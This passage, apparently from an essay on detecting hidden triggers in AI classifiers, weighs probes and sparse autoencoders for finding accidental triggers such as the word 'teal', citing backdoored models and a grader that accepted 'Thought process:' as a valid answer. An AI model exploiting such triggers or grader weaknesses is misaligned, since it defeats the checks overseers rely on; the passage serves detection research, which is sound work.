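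Probes have a different problem. Anthropic's backdoored models had learned a distinct second way of behaving, which was easy to see in their activations. But when "teal" makes the club's classifier hold back a harmless message, the activations may look just like those for an abusive one, in which case a probe couldn't tell the two apart.

Sparse autoencoders might reveal why an accidental trigger works, but a tester has to find the trigger first. The tester could then compare the features that are active for "teal" with those for "navy" and "turquoise", remove the ones that differ, and see whether the verdict changes.

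All these methods could be tested directly with existing material. Researchers could apply each method to the models in which Land and Bartolo confirmed under-trained tokens, or to the grader that accepted "Thought process:" as an answer, without giving it the known expressions. They could then count how many of those expressions each method finds.
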